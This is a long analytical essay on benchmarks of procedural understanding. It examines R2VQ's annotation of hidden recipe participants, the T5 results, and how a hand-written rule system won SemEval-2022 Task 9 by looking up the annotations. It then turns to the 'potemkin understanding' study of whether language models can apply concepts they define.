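The corpus that Pustejovsky and colleagues described in 2021 differs a good deal from the one they released. They began with 103,000 recipes from three commercial websites, AllRecipes, Epicurious and Food Network, and had 11,000 left after removing duplicates and recipes of unusual length. A program grouped these into 100 clusters by title, and they drew 20 recipes from each cluster, for a total of 2,000 recipes covering many kinds of dish. They planned six question families, including one about the orientation of objects (such as how someone holds a bowl while pouring batter from it) and one about the order of events (such as whether cooking or draining the bacon comes first).

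In late 2021 the group instead released 1,000 recipes for a public contest, all from two open recipe wikis and under Creative Commons licences. Copyright probably explains the change, since Tu and colleagues mention it as an obstacle when discussing the videos. They found pictures for only 1,927 cooking actions, roughly one in seven, and a picture might show the right action with the wrong ingredients. Contestants could answer the questions from text alone.

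The contest paper lists five question families. Orientation, a family about physical space, is no longer included. Event ordering is not one of the five either, though it still appears among the sample questions on the contest's web page, hosted by SemEval (2021), a series of public language-processing contests. The 2021 definition requires a test to cover a whole domain, so losing the orientation family makes R2VQ a weaker example of the idea behind it.

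### Annotating what the text leaves out

The questions come from annotations, which are labels that programs and student annotators attached to the recipes. First, software split each recipe into words and marked their grammatical roles. A second program labelled semantic roles, which describe who does what to what. In "Cut the broccoli into flowerets", the broccoli is the thing affected and the flowerets are the result. People then corrected these labels.

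Next, a program trained on 100 hand-labelled recipes marked the cooking actions, ingredients, tools and "habitats", the group's word for the places where actions happen. Students also corrected these labels and linked each ingredient, tool and habitat to its verb. Then they added the hidden participants, the things an action involves that its sentence doesn't mention. *Dense Paraphrasing for Textual Enrichment* (Tu, Rim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. A drop argument is left out of its sentence but can be recovered from an earlier one, like the onions in "Chop onions. Simmer until browned." A shadow argument is part of the action's meaning, like the water needed to cook pasta. In one released recipe, the sentence "Beat butter and curd cheese into a cream" has a hidden tool, a mixer, and a hidden habitat, a bowl.

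Finally, the students linked all mentions of the same thing across the recipe, so that the apples, the peeled apples and the wedges form a single chain.

Two students independently annotated the same 50 recipes to check how far they agreed. Tu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which allows for chance. If two people agree on a share *p* of the labels, and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

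κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Agreement between the students (κ) was 0.90 for participants mentioned in the text and 0.61 for hidden ones. Some of the disagreement came from ingredients that one student had missed, and some from tools that were a matter of taste, since a cook can whisk eggs with a whisk, a fork or chopsticks. A single student annotated each of the other recipes, so the reference answer about a hidden tool may be only one of several plausible choices. A system that answers "a fork" gets no marks if the student wrote "whisk".

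### Question families, from CLEVR to cooking

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced question families for a different problem. Programs that answered questions about photographs often used shortcuts. For example, people tend to ask what covers the ground when it is covered in snow, so "snow" is a good guess even without the photograph. Johnson and colleagues replaced photographs with 100,000 computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and kept a complete record of each one.

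In CLEVR, a question family combines one program template with several text templates. To make the question "How many red things are there?", the generator fills in the colour in both. The program version is

count(filter_color(red, scene()))

and running it on the record of a scene picks out the red objects and counts them. Nobody has to write the answer. With 90 families and about four wordings for each, Johnson and colleagues produced nearly a million questions.

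Johnson and colleagues also rejected questions with superfluous parts, such as one about the cube to the right of the sphere in a scene with only one cube, and they balanced the answers within each question family. As a result, a model given the questions but not the pictures got about 12.5% right on colours, the same as guessing among eight colours. They still warned that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might score well and be useless outside it. According to *DDRprog* (2018), CLEVR looked difficult at first, but new designs quickly solved it.

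R2VQ works in much the same way, but uses the annotated recipe instead of the scene record. The table gives one appelkoek question for each family. All but the first are published examples, with the English lightly edited.

| Family | Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | Counting | How many actions does it take to process the apples? | 4 or 5 |
| Elision | Finding an omitted ingredient | What should you sprinkle over the wedges? | cinnamon sugar |
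| Implicit | Supplying an unstated tool or place | How do you cut the peeled apples into wedges? | by using a knife |
| Object lifespan | Following an ingredient as it changes | What's in the appelkoek? | apples, batter and cinnamon sugar |
| Semantic role | Finding times, manners and so on | How long should you bake the appelkoek? | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Location change | Tracking where an ingredient is | Where was the batter when you pressed in the wedges? | still in the pan |
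| Habitat state | Tracking what a container holds | What is already in the bowl when you add the egg and milk? | butter and dry ingredients |

The first five question families come from the contest. *Competence-based Question Generation* (Tu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2022) added the last two, although the contest already had some questions about location. The last question involves a bowl that the recipe never mentions.

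This recipe alone shows how hard it is to choose reference answers. When a contestant asked about counting questions on the contest forum (t.dryjanski, 2021, *Question Categories*), the organisers replied that the answer is the number of cooking events that involve the ingredient. Peeling, cutting, pressing and sprinkling all involve the apples, which makes four, but baking would be a fifth if the cake still counts as apples. The contest paper gives just "apples" as the answer to "What's in the appelkoek?", so the fuller answer in the table would have scored zero under exact match. Both papers also print the baking time as "20 to 35 minutes", which contradicts the recipe.

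The wording of some questions was also ambiguous. kartikaggarwal98 (2021), in *"How do you" questions ambiguity!*, pointed out two questions about one recipe, both about actions whose hidden tool was a mixer. The reference answer to "How do you mash the quargel in the bowl?" (quargel is a cheese) was "by using a mixer", but the reference answer to "How do you beat butter and curd cheese?" was the recipe's own instruction. The two questions come from different families that share a phrasing, so a person couldn't tell from the question which kind of answer to give. Tu and colleagues later used "What do you use to ...?" in their template for tools.

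R2VQ also lacks CLEVR's balanced answers. Tu and colleagues describe no step that balances them, and one step makes them less balanced. If no student has recorded a tool for an action, the program fills in the most common tool for that verb, so every unlabelled "cut" gets a knife. A system could learn from the training questions that cutting goes with knives and answer without looking at the recipe. People also know this, but a question that needs only the usual pairing doesn't test whether a system can apply knowledge to a new situation.

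### From "apples" to "peeled apples"

The group uses the term "dense paraphrasing" for rewriting a text to include what the reader would otherwise have to supply, without changing its meaning. For example, "Chop onions, saute until browned" becomes a longer passage in which the cook chops the onions on a board with a knife to get chopped onions, then fries those in a pan with a spatula to get sautéed chopped onions. An ordinary paraphrase might only replace "chop" with "cut".

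To automate part of this, the group sorted 208 verb meanings by hand into those that transform an object, those that move it and those that do neither. When a verb transforms an ingredient, the program puts the verb's past participle in front of the ingredient's name. After the peeling step, "apples" becomes "peeled apples", so the next step's question is about cutting peeled apples. When a verb only moves the ingredient, as "pour" does, the name stays the same and the program records a new location. The program keeps only the last one or two changes, because names like "sautéed chopped peeled onions" soon become unreadable. Some results are still odd, such as "mixed apple" and "drained water".

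Other questions require information from the whole recipe. The program finds out what is in the appelkoek by starting at the finished cake and working back through the actions that produced it, collecting the main ingredients. It answers the question about the batter by comparing the batter's location during the pressing step with its location in the previous step that used the batter. The batter is in the same pan in both steps, so the answer begins with "still". If the batter had moved to a second pan, the answer would be "in another pan". A system that answers "in the pan" gets no credit under exact match, even though the batter is in the pan.

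Four people who had worked on the annotations rated the generated questions and answers from 1 to 5. The dense-paraphrased and whole-recipe questions averaged 4.74 for grammar, 4.56 for relevance and 4.53 for answer completeness, all slightly lower than the simpler questions' scores. Object lifespan questions scored lowest for completeness, at 4.36, and the less useful ones included "What is in the chopped tomatoes?", with the answer "tomatoes".

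### The T5 experiment

Tu, Rim and Pustejovsky tested whether such questions are harder for a language model than ordinary ones. They generated three sets of questions from the same recipes. In the explicit set, all the participants in the action appear in the text. In the hidden set, at least one participant is usually missing from the text (counting questions are an exception). The enhanced set contains the dense-paraphrased questions and the two new families. They fine-tuned a separate copy of T5, a text-generation model from Google, on each set, with 800 recipes for training and another 100 for testing. The model received the full recipe with each question.

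They scored the answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. If the reference answer is "cinnamon sugar" and the system answers "sugar", the shares are 1 and ½, so F1 is ⅔, while exact match is 0.

The table gives exact-match scores as percentages, with the number of test questions in brackets. For the last column, the recipe also included the group's annotations.

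| Family | Explicit | Hidden | Enhanced | Enhanced, with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role | 92.6 (700) | 90.5 (1,064) | 84.4 (135) | 60.0 |
| Elision | 66.7 (622) | 27.6 (598) | 25.2 (340) | 40.9 |
| Implicit | 62.4 (527) | 59.7 (650) | 48.3 (261) | 70.9 |
| Object lifespan | 40.6 (69) | 23.4 (124) | 10.6 (312) | 14.1 |
| Cardinality | – | 71.1 (529) | – | – |
| Location change | – | – | 56.5 (1,020) | 60.0 |
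| Habitat state | – | – | 9.0 (536) | 18.7 |
| All | 73.7 | 64.8 | 37.7 | 44.6 |

Tu and colleagues concluded from the falling totals that competence-based questions pose new challenges to existing systems. They write in their abstract that "even large pretrained language models" do poorly on these questions, but they tested only T5-base, which was fairly small even in 2022.

### How much of the drop survives

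The totals are not directly comparable, because the three sets contain different mixtures of question families. Semantic-role questions, the easiest family, make up 36% of the explicit set and only 5% of the enhanced set. Location change and habitat state make up 60% of the enhanced set and don't occur in the other two. So the total could have fallen even if the model had done equally well on every family the sets share.

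One remedy is to weight the four shared families the same way in every set. With the explicit set's proportions, exact match is 74.0% for the explicit questions, 59.2% for the hidden and 52.6% for the enhanced. (The first figure should equal the published 73.7%, but that total doesn't quite agree with the family scores.) The drop from explicit to enhanced shrinks from 36 points to 21, but the drop from explicit to hidden grows from 9 points to 15, because the hidden set has relatively few elision questions and many counting questions, on which the model did well.

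Elision accounts for nearly 13 of those 15 points. When a sentence leaves out ingredients, the model's score on naming them falls from 66.7% to 27.6%. Hiding participants lowers the score on the implicit family only from 62.4% to 59.7%, which is surprising if questions about unstated tools test competence. The drop is probably small because verbs predict their tools well, so the model can answer from the usual pairings whether or not the tool appears in the text.

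Some of the elision drop must come from longer answers, since hidden ingredients tend to make the lists longer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each ingredient right, independently of the others. It will match a one-ingredient answer exactly 80% of the time, a three-ingredient answer 51% of the time and a five-ingredient answer 33% of the time, with no change in how well it understands the recipe. F1 penalizes longer answers less, but on elision it still falls 25 points, from 75.6 to 50.9, compared with 39 points for exact match. In the object lifespan family, exact match falls from 40.6% to 23.4%, but F1 falls only from 58.4 to 54.4. The 40.6% for explicit questions is also based on just 69 questions and has a standard error of about six points.

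With the same weights as before, F1 for the three sets is 81.8, 72.5 and 65.4. F1 has its own bias, because a longer list offers more chances for partial credit, but both measures at least show the same trend.

The amount of training also differed. The model had 4,287 implicit questions to learn from in the hidden set and 1,385 in the enhanced set, which could explain much of its fall from 59.7% to 48.3%. The dense paraphrasing paper reports the same model's results on three of the enhanced families, with identical numbers of questions, after training on those three alone. Elision scored 35.3% instead of 25.2% and object lifespan 18.5% instead of 10.6%, while implicit hardly changed. If a different training mixture can move a family's score by ten points, the small differences between the hidden and enhanced columns don't mean much. A drop of 39 points is harder to dismiss, though students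 who overlooked hidden ingredients will have left some reference answers incomplete, which would also lower the elision score.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the totals suggest. T5-base was much worse at listing ingredients when the sentence didn't contain them, and very bad at tracking a bowl's contents through a whole recipe, but it handled unstated tools about as well as stated ones.

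### Adding the annotations

For the last column of the table, Tu and colleagues inserted the hidden participants into the recipe as extra phrases. For example, an instruction to sauté until browned also mentioned the spatula, the chopped onions and the resulting sautéed onions. The total score rose from 37.7% to 44.6%, which they take as evidence that the annotations contain competence-based knowledge.

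They do, but for many questions they also contain the answer. The biggest gain was on implicit questions, from 48.3% to 70.9%, and a system that can read "using a spatula" no longer has to infer the spatula. The gain shows that missing information was a large part of the model's problem, but not that the model became better at inferring it. In the dense paraphrasing paper, implicit questions gained a similar 23 points, but elision questions gained only 6, compared with 16 here, so the benefit for ingredients seems to depend on the training.

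The annotations lowered the score on semantic-role questions from 84.4% to 60.0%, or from 114 right answers out of 135 to 81. A system can answer these questions, such as the one about baking time, by copying a phrase from the recipe, and Tu and colleagues think the inserted phrases interfered with copying. They suggest training the model on a different form of input to avoid this. The enhanced set has so few semantic-role questions that the drop took only about one point off the total score, so a leaderboard that reported only the total would have shown an improvement.

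### Newer models

Later models are much better at keeping track of ingredients, at least when the questions have short answers. Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata (2025), in *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation*, used Japanese recipes from the public broadcaster NHK. They asked models which earlier step an instruction refers to, whether an ingredient is still unused after a given step, and which items on the counter contain it. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 82.4%. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that was also given a photograph of the finished dish reached 91.9% after fine-tuning on 60 recipes.

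The answers were numbers, letters, or "true" and "false". This format avoids R2VQ's problem with long lists, but it also means the scores can't be compared with T5's. The averages could still mislead, since Llama 3.1 70B got 83.5% on tracing ingredients and 22.4% on references to earlier steps.

Toyooka and colleagues also examined the errors the fine-tuned Qwen model still made. In one recipe, the cook fries a hamburger steak, throws away the oil left in the pan, and makes a sauce in the same pan. The model answered that the sauce contained the oil. In another, the cook sets aside some of a soy sauce marinade for dipping and soaks the fish in the rest. The model failed to list the fish among the things that contained soy sauce.

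## How rules won the recipe contest

The Brandeis group and colleagues in Rome ran the recipe questions as a public contest, Task 9 of SemEval-2022. The organisers ranked teams by exact match on 3,442 questions about the 100 test recipes. The winning team came from Samsung's research centre in Warsaw. Its paper, *Samsung Research Poland (SRPOL) at SemEval-2022 Task 9* (Dryjański, Zaleska and colleagues, 2022), describes a program made almost entirely of hand-written rules, which scored 92.5%. The team also gave six linguists a sample of the contest's questions, and they scored 52%.

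### The ranking

The table leaves out one team whose predictions did not pass the organisers' scoring script.

| Entry | Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (SRPOL) | Rules that look up the annotations | 92.53 | 94.34 |
| ITNLP&QMUL | T5, with annotations inserted in the recipe | 91.33 | 94.23 |
| PINGAN AI | BERT with annotations, plus some rules | 78.21 | 82.62 |
| Slug | T5, with hidden participants added to the recipe | 69.49 | 77.37 |
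| Organisers' baseline, text and pictures | VL-T5 | 69.37 | 77.77 |
| Organisers' baseline, text only | T5 | 65.34 | 75.22 |
| ych | Not described | 10.23 | 10.23 |
| UoR | Text plus automatic captions for the pictures | 5.90 | 15.78 |

About a tenth of the test questions had no answer in the recipe, so the right response was "N/A". A system that answered "N/A" to everything would have scored about 10% on both measures, which may be how ych got its result.

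The pictures mattered little. In *Questions about images*, Quadcore (2021) asked on the contest forum for an example of a question that needed a picture. The organisers replied that pictures could improve the text answers, but didn't give an example. Samsung's evaluators looked at 500 pictures and found 62 that helped with a question. Many of the others belonged to a different step of the recipe. None of the top four teams used pictures. The organisers' VL-T5, an extension of T5 that accepts images, beat plain T5 by four points. However, the organisers didn't report how VL-T5 does without pictures, so the gain could come from the model itself rather than the pictures.

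### Inside the Samsung system

Every question in the data had an ID number. In December 2021 t.dryjanski, who later submitted Samsung's winning entry, pointed out on the forum that the first part of the number seemed to reveal the question's type, including in the test data. The organisers then banned teams from using the ID numbers but let them use the annotations of the test recipes.

The ban made little difference because a question's wording also revealed its type. Samsung's team sorted the questions into 17 types with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Questions starting with "How many times" ask for a count of uses, those starting with "What should" ask for an omitted ingredient, and those containing "which comes first" ask about the order of events.

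The program then passes the question to a handler, a routine for that type of question. The handler picks out the question's verb and object and searches the annotations for a step with the same verb and object. It reads the label that this type of question asks about and formats the result like the reference answers.

Dryjański and colleagues trace the question "Where do you saute minced meat?" through the system. The opening words match the pattern for location questions, the verb is "saute" and the object is "minced meat". Two sentences in the recipe contain the verb. The handler skips the first, "Saute onion in 2 tablespoons of olive oil", because the annotations mark the onion, not the meat, as the thing affected. The second begins "In a separate pan saute minced meat". Its annotations mark the meat as the thing affected and "in a separate pan" as the location, so the handler returns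 that phrase.

That answer was in the recipe, but the same method works when the answer isn't there, as with the earlier question about how to mash the quargel. In the data quoted in the forum thread *"How do you" questions ambiguity!*, the line for the word "Mash" includes the entry "Tool=mixer", which a student had added. A program only has to find that entry and write "by using a" before "mixer".

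Questions that begin "How do you" were the hardest to handle, because the expected answer might be a tool, an instrument such as heat, a manner or a goal. Samsung's handler tries these labels in turn and returns the first it finds. The team chose the order by testing it on the validation questions.

Two neural models backed up the rules. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, supplied an answer if the rules found none and its confidence was above 98%. The other model, which the team added after the contest, changed an answer to "N/A" if its confidence was at least 99%. Together they raised the score by 0.145 percentage points, or five questions out of 3,442.

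### What the annotations contributed

Samsung's team also trained ELECTRA to answer from the recipe text alone, and it scored 31%. The difference between 31% and 92.5% exaggerates the value of the annotations, because ELECTRA could only copy a stretch of the recipe or answer "N/A". The reference answer to an event-order question is something like "the first event", which no recipe contains. The team calculated that even a perfect copying system would score only 35%. The organisers' T5, which writes its own answers, scored 65% from the text alone.

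The runners-up, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2022), made a fairer comparison in *HIT&QMUL at SemEval-2022 Task 9* by fine-tuning the same T5 model with and without annotations inserted in the recipes. The table gives exact-match scores on the validation questions, in per cent.

| Questions | Recipe text only | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated tools and places, omitted ingredients, object lifespan | 46.8 | 87.3 |
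| Counting | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Event order and unanswerable questions | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Mostly answers to copy from the text | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| All | 66.7 | 89.9 |

The annotations added 23 points overall and over 40 on questions whose answers the recipe leaves out. They didn't help on questions where the model could copy the answer. Model size mattered far less. With annotations, T5-base scored 89.6%, and the much larger T5-3B scored 90.5%.

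Zhai and colleagues had no separate rules for each type of question and still finished only 1.2 points behind Samsung. *PINGAN_AI at SemEval-2022 Task 9* (Ruan, Hou and Jiang, 2022) describes the third-place system, which used rules for some question types and BERT for the rest. The BERT model's F1 rose from 61 to 89 when the team added annotations to the text, worded like the reference answers. For example, a step with a hidden knife gained the words "by using a knife". Annotations did not guarantee a high score, since Slug also added the hidden participants and barely beat the organisers' baseline.

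Looking things up worked so well because the organisers had made the answers by lookup too, as SemEval's contest page explains. Samsung's handlers ran much the same queries on the same annotations. In effect, the team had to reconstruct the organisers' program from 26,526 training questions with answers.

Dryjański and colleagues assumed that the annotations partly stand in for the general knowledge that a machine lacks. But the annotations record which tool the cook uses in one step of one recipe. The defence would be good if they recorded general facts instead, such as that people cut apples with knives. The student who wrote "Tool=mixer" had already applied general knowledge to a new situation, which is the ability the contest was supposed to test.

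### Why the linguists scored 52%

The six linguists studied the training data to learn what the questions and answers looked like, then answered 2,000 questions drawn at random from the validation set. They saw the recipes and pictures but not the annotations, so they had to infer what Samsung's program could look up. The next table gives the systems' scores on the test set, but this matters little because Samsung's program scored about the same on both sets (93.9% on validation).

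| Type of question | Samsung's system | Linguists | ELECTRA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event comes first | 96.7 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
| How many tools or containers | 98.4 | 77.1 | 10.2 |
| How many actions | 87.8 | 52.7 | 8.9 |
| "How do you ..." | 87.0 | 37.1 | 23.9 |
| Omitted ingredients | 89.5 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| "How did you get ..." | 88.7 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| All 17 types | 92.5 | 52.0 | 31.0 |

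The linguists did nearly as well as the program when there were only a few possible answers. They did worst when they had to compose an answer, since there are many ways to word one. Asked how the cook got the hot chocolate, one linguist wrote "by mixing the mixture with hot water or milk in a mug". The reference answer was "by mixing the hot water, milk and mixture in the mug". The linguist's answer scores zero under exact match, but its F1 is 0.84 if articles are ignored.

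Other answers differed in how far they broke mixtures down into ingredients. For "What should be tossed?", the reference was "the rice mixture and yogurt mixture", while a linguist listed individual ingredients such as yogurt, sour cream and mustard. For "What's in the mixture?", a linguist gave seven ingredients, while the reference was "the egg and mixture", which is circular. Answers to "How do you slice the tomatoes?" differed in another way, since a linguist described the manner ("slice the tomatoes thinly") and the reference gave the tool ("by using a knife").

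Contestants had anticipated the scoring problem. In *How to evaluate?*, kartikaggarwal98 (2021) asked whether "spoon" would count if the reference was "by using a spoon", and the organisers confirmed that it would get zero for exact match. A system can learn such wording conventions from thousands of training examples. This helps to explain why the T5 model that Zhai and colleagues trained on plain text scored 66.7% on the validation questions, well above the linguists' 52%, even though it had no annotations either.

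When Samsung's team compared the linguists' answers with the references by hand, 73% had the same meaning. Some of the other 27% were due to faulty references rather than human mistakes. Some questions appeared twice for the same recipe with different answers. For example, "How many bowls are used?" had the answers "N/A" and "1". Many questions marked as unanswerable did have an answer in the recipe. The team suspected that the organisers had taken these questions from other recipes and assumed they wouldn't apply, but recipes share so many words that they often did. Dryjański and colleagues don't say how many of the mismatches came from faulty references, so neither 52% nor 73% is a good measure of how well people understand recipes.

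### The organisers' account

Tu and colleagues accept much of this in the contest paper. They write that the systems improved mainly by making hidden information explicit in the text. They acknowledge that the "how" questions are ambiguous and plan to make some of them more specific. They also say that exact match may be too strict and suggest measuring similarity in meaning as well. They concede that many pictures don't match their recipe steps.

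They attribute most of the leading systems' errors to "how" questions and counting. They conclude that counting is still hard for current neural models, partly because ingredients change names as a recipe goes on.

Samsung's own figures don't quite support this. If the test had the same mix of question types as the validation set, "How do you" questions caused about 23% of the program's errors and counting about 15%. Adding the "How did you get" questions brings the total to 46%, still less than half. Omitted ingredients caused another 19%. Zhai and colleagues scored lowest on counting, but people found it hard too. The linguists got only 42% right when asked how many times the cook used a tool or container. The answer depends partly on how many hidden spoons and bowls a student had recorded, which nobody can tell from the recipe.

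### The idea or the execution

Most of these faults don't come from the competence-based idea. The definition by Pustejovsky and colleagues doesn't require organisers to hand out the annotations with the test, and CLEVR's designers gave systems the pictures without the scene records. Ambiguous questions, wrong "N/A" labels and strict scoring can spoil any benchmark.

The main safeguard in competence-based testing is to score each question type separately, so that a high total can't hide a weakness. This didn't protect the contest, because the same lookup worked for every type. Samsung's program scored at least 85% on all 17, so by that standard it had mastered the whole domain. Separate scores can expose a shortcut only if it fails on some types.

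The definition also requires success in new situations, and Samsung's team tested this more thoroughly than the contest did. They took four sets of instructions on make-up, furniture assembly and Christmas decorations, annotated them by hand, and had linguists write about 20 questions for each in the contest's style. The unchanged program scored between 40% and 50%, or about 60% counting answers that were right but worded differently. The sample is small, but the drop from 92.5% is far too large to be chance. Some of the skill carried over, though only after people had annotated the new texts. The team calls automatic annotation the missing component of a complete system.

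The contest's coverage was also incomplete. Samsung's team asked linguists who hadn't seen the contest's questions to write their own about five recipes. They wrote about 100, including four kinds that the contest lacked: quantities, types of ingredient, yes-or-no questions and the name of the dish. A cook would surely want to know how many tablespoons of vinegar to add. But all 17 of the contest's question types appeared at least once in the linguists' questions, so the types the organisers did choose were reasonable.

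### What a repaired test would change

The most important fix is to give systems only the recipe and withhold the annotations, which organisers can still use to write questions and check answers. More varied wording in the questions would help less. The linguists' own questions were much more varied than the contest's, and Samsung's team reports that keywords would still have been enough to sort them. A clear question usually shows what kind of answer is needed, which does no harm if the system still has to work out the answer.

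The reference answers also need improving. In a later paper, Tu and colleagues suggest allowing several valid answers. Another option is to let a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) argues that exact match and F1 are unfair to current models, which often put a correct answer inside a longer reply. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, uses such a judge. Scores were higher than with the old method, most of all for lists and free text, where the linguists also lost most of their marks.

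A judge also makes errors. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a test about real estate, a judge rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, and accepted lists of items as answers to "how many" questions. Its overall scores were within about 0.3 points of exact match for all four models tested, but the designers kept exact match. For recipes, a simple program could compare lists regardless of order and check counts as numbers, so that only free-form answers would need a judge. A judge also cannot correct a bad reference answer. The judge in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* must treat the reference as correct and never sees the document, so a judge of that kind would probably reject the linguist's seven ingredients in favour of "the egg and mixture".

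*Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (Batra, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with some of these repairs. It covers 231 cooking videos with written steps. A model gets the steps as text, video or both, along with each verb. It has to list the ingredients that the action affects and any others they are combined with, including ingredients that the step doesn't mention. The scoring ignores the order of the list and gives partial credit for similar names. GPT-4o had difficulty with the unmentioned ingredients. A smaller model, Qwen2-VL, did better after fine-tuning on examples that GPT-4o had labelled. Its F1 for unmentioned ingredients that an action affects was 17% higher than GPT-4o's in relative terms. The annotators left out tools, which avoids disputes over whisks and forks but means the test doesn't measure whether a model knows which tool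 a step requires.

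## Defining a concept and using it

The recipe questions gave marks only for using knowledge, but teachers often assume that a student who can explain what a haiku is could also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same assumption is safe for a language model. They use "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model gives answers that would show understanding in a person, but lacks that understanding. The term is named after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

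In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When then asked to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a four-line poem, it chose "soft", though the word had to rhyme with "out". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

### Why exams work on people

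No test can cover every use of a concept. To check whether someone understands haiku, an examiner can ask about only a handful of poems, not every poem ever written. Mancoridis and colleagues think a handful is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, a person who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

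To state this formally, let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

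if *f* ∈ *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, only a person with the correct interpretation gets every question in the keystone right. Suppose that people have only the first three interpretations in this table:

| Interpretation | Definition: "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | Poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | Poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
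| Correct (*f*\*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A language model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definition is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation accept it. The 5-7-5 poem isn't a keystone, because the person who accepts any three-line poem also judges it correctly. The model would pass an exam that asked only for the definition, yet it wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call a text misjudged in this way a potemkin.

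Let *M* be the set of interpretations that models can have. The paper's main formal result is that keystones made for people are valid for models if *M* = *H*. The abstract makes the stronger claim that exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That doesn't follow, because an exam works for a model if it catches that model's mistakes, whether or not people make them too. For example, the 5-8-5 poem is also a keystone for the people in the table, and the model fails it, although no person shares the model's interpretation. But an examiner who knows only how people go wrong can't be sure the exam will catch a model's mistakes.

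A score still predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of questions from Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, should correctly answer about 95% of the rest. But it may not be able to do anything else with the concepts the questions test.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

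The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, all from 2024 or early 2025. They chose 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept. The researchers graded these 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

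They then set three kinds of task. In classification, a model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met some extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one editing task, GPT-4o was given the last two lines of a haiku and had to complete the first, which ended in "man". The first line of a haiku has five syllables, so it needed to add four. Mancoridis and colleagues report that it stated the 5-7-5 rule correctly but got the line wrong.

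The classification tests for literature and game theory had ten examples per concept, half of them true instances. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They recruited three psychologists through a freelancing site to judge whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and used the majority view as the reference answer.

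### What the potemkin rates mean

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Because nearly all the definitions were correct, these figures are close to plain error rates, except that the researchers doubled the one for classification. If *a* is a model's accuracy, its classification rate is

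2 × (1 − *a*),

so a rate of 0.55 means an accuracy of 72.5%. The models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong.

There is a reason for the doubling. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so if it knows some answers and guesses the rest, its errors reveal only half of what it didn't know. On the doubled scale, 1 means guessing throughout. But the scale has confused readers. The trade news story PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks* took the figure to mean that models failed more than half the time. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, made the opposite mistake by halving all three rates, which gave about 20% for generation and editing. The correct figure for both is 40%. (The conference version of the paper also prints 0.44 as the overall classification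 rate, though the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

The next table undoes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates within each field.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the fewest errors in classification and by far the most in generation, while the biases show the reverse. If the models' only problem were that they didn't understand certain concepts, the same fields should be hard in every column. The tasks probably differ a good deal in what they require besides understanding the concept.

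For game theory, a model had to invent payoff tables, which list what each player gets for every combination of choices. One prompt called for a three-by-three table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. The prompt could also forbid repeated numbers. A student who understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts to build such a table. One condition on the list is impossible to meet because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice. In a symmetric game, each player's payoffs mirror the other's, so every number appears in both sets. This condition could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers.

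In the literary tasks, each prompt combined a random theme, word and rule of form. A model might have to write a Shakespearean sonnet without any pronouns, which many people who know what a sonnet is could not do. These requirements are auxiliary task demands, and the researchers' graders checked whether answers met them. Classification had few such demands, but whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion. The fairest evidence is probably the classification of literary and game theory examples, where the models were wrong about a quarter of the time, still a poor result given that they could define nearly all the concepts.

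The overall editing rate is mostly a result about game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits.

### Models that contradict themselves

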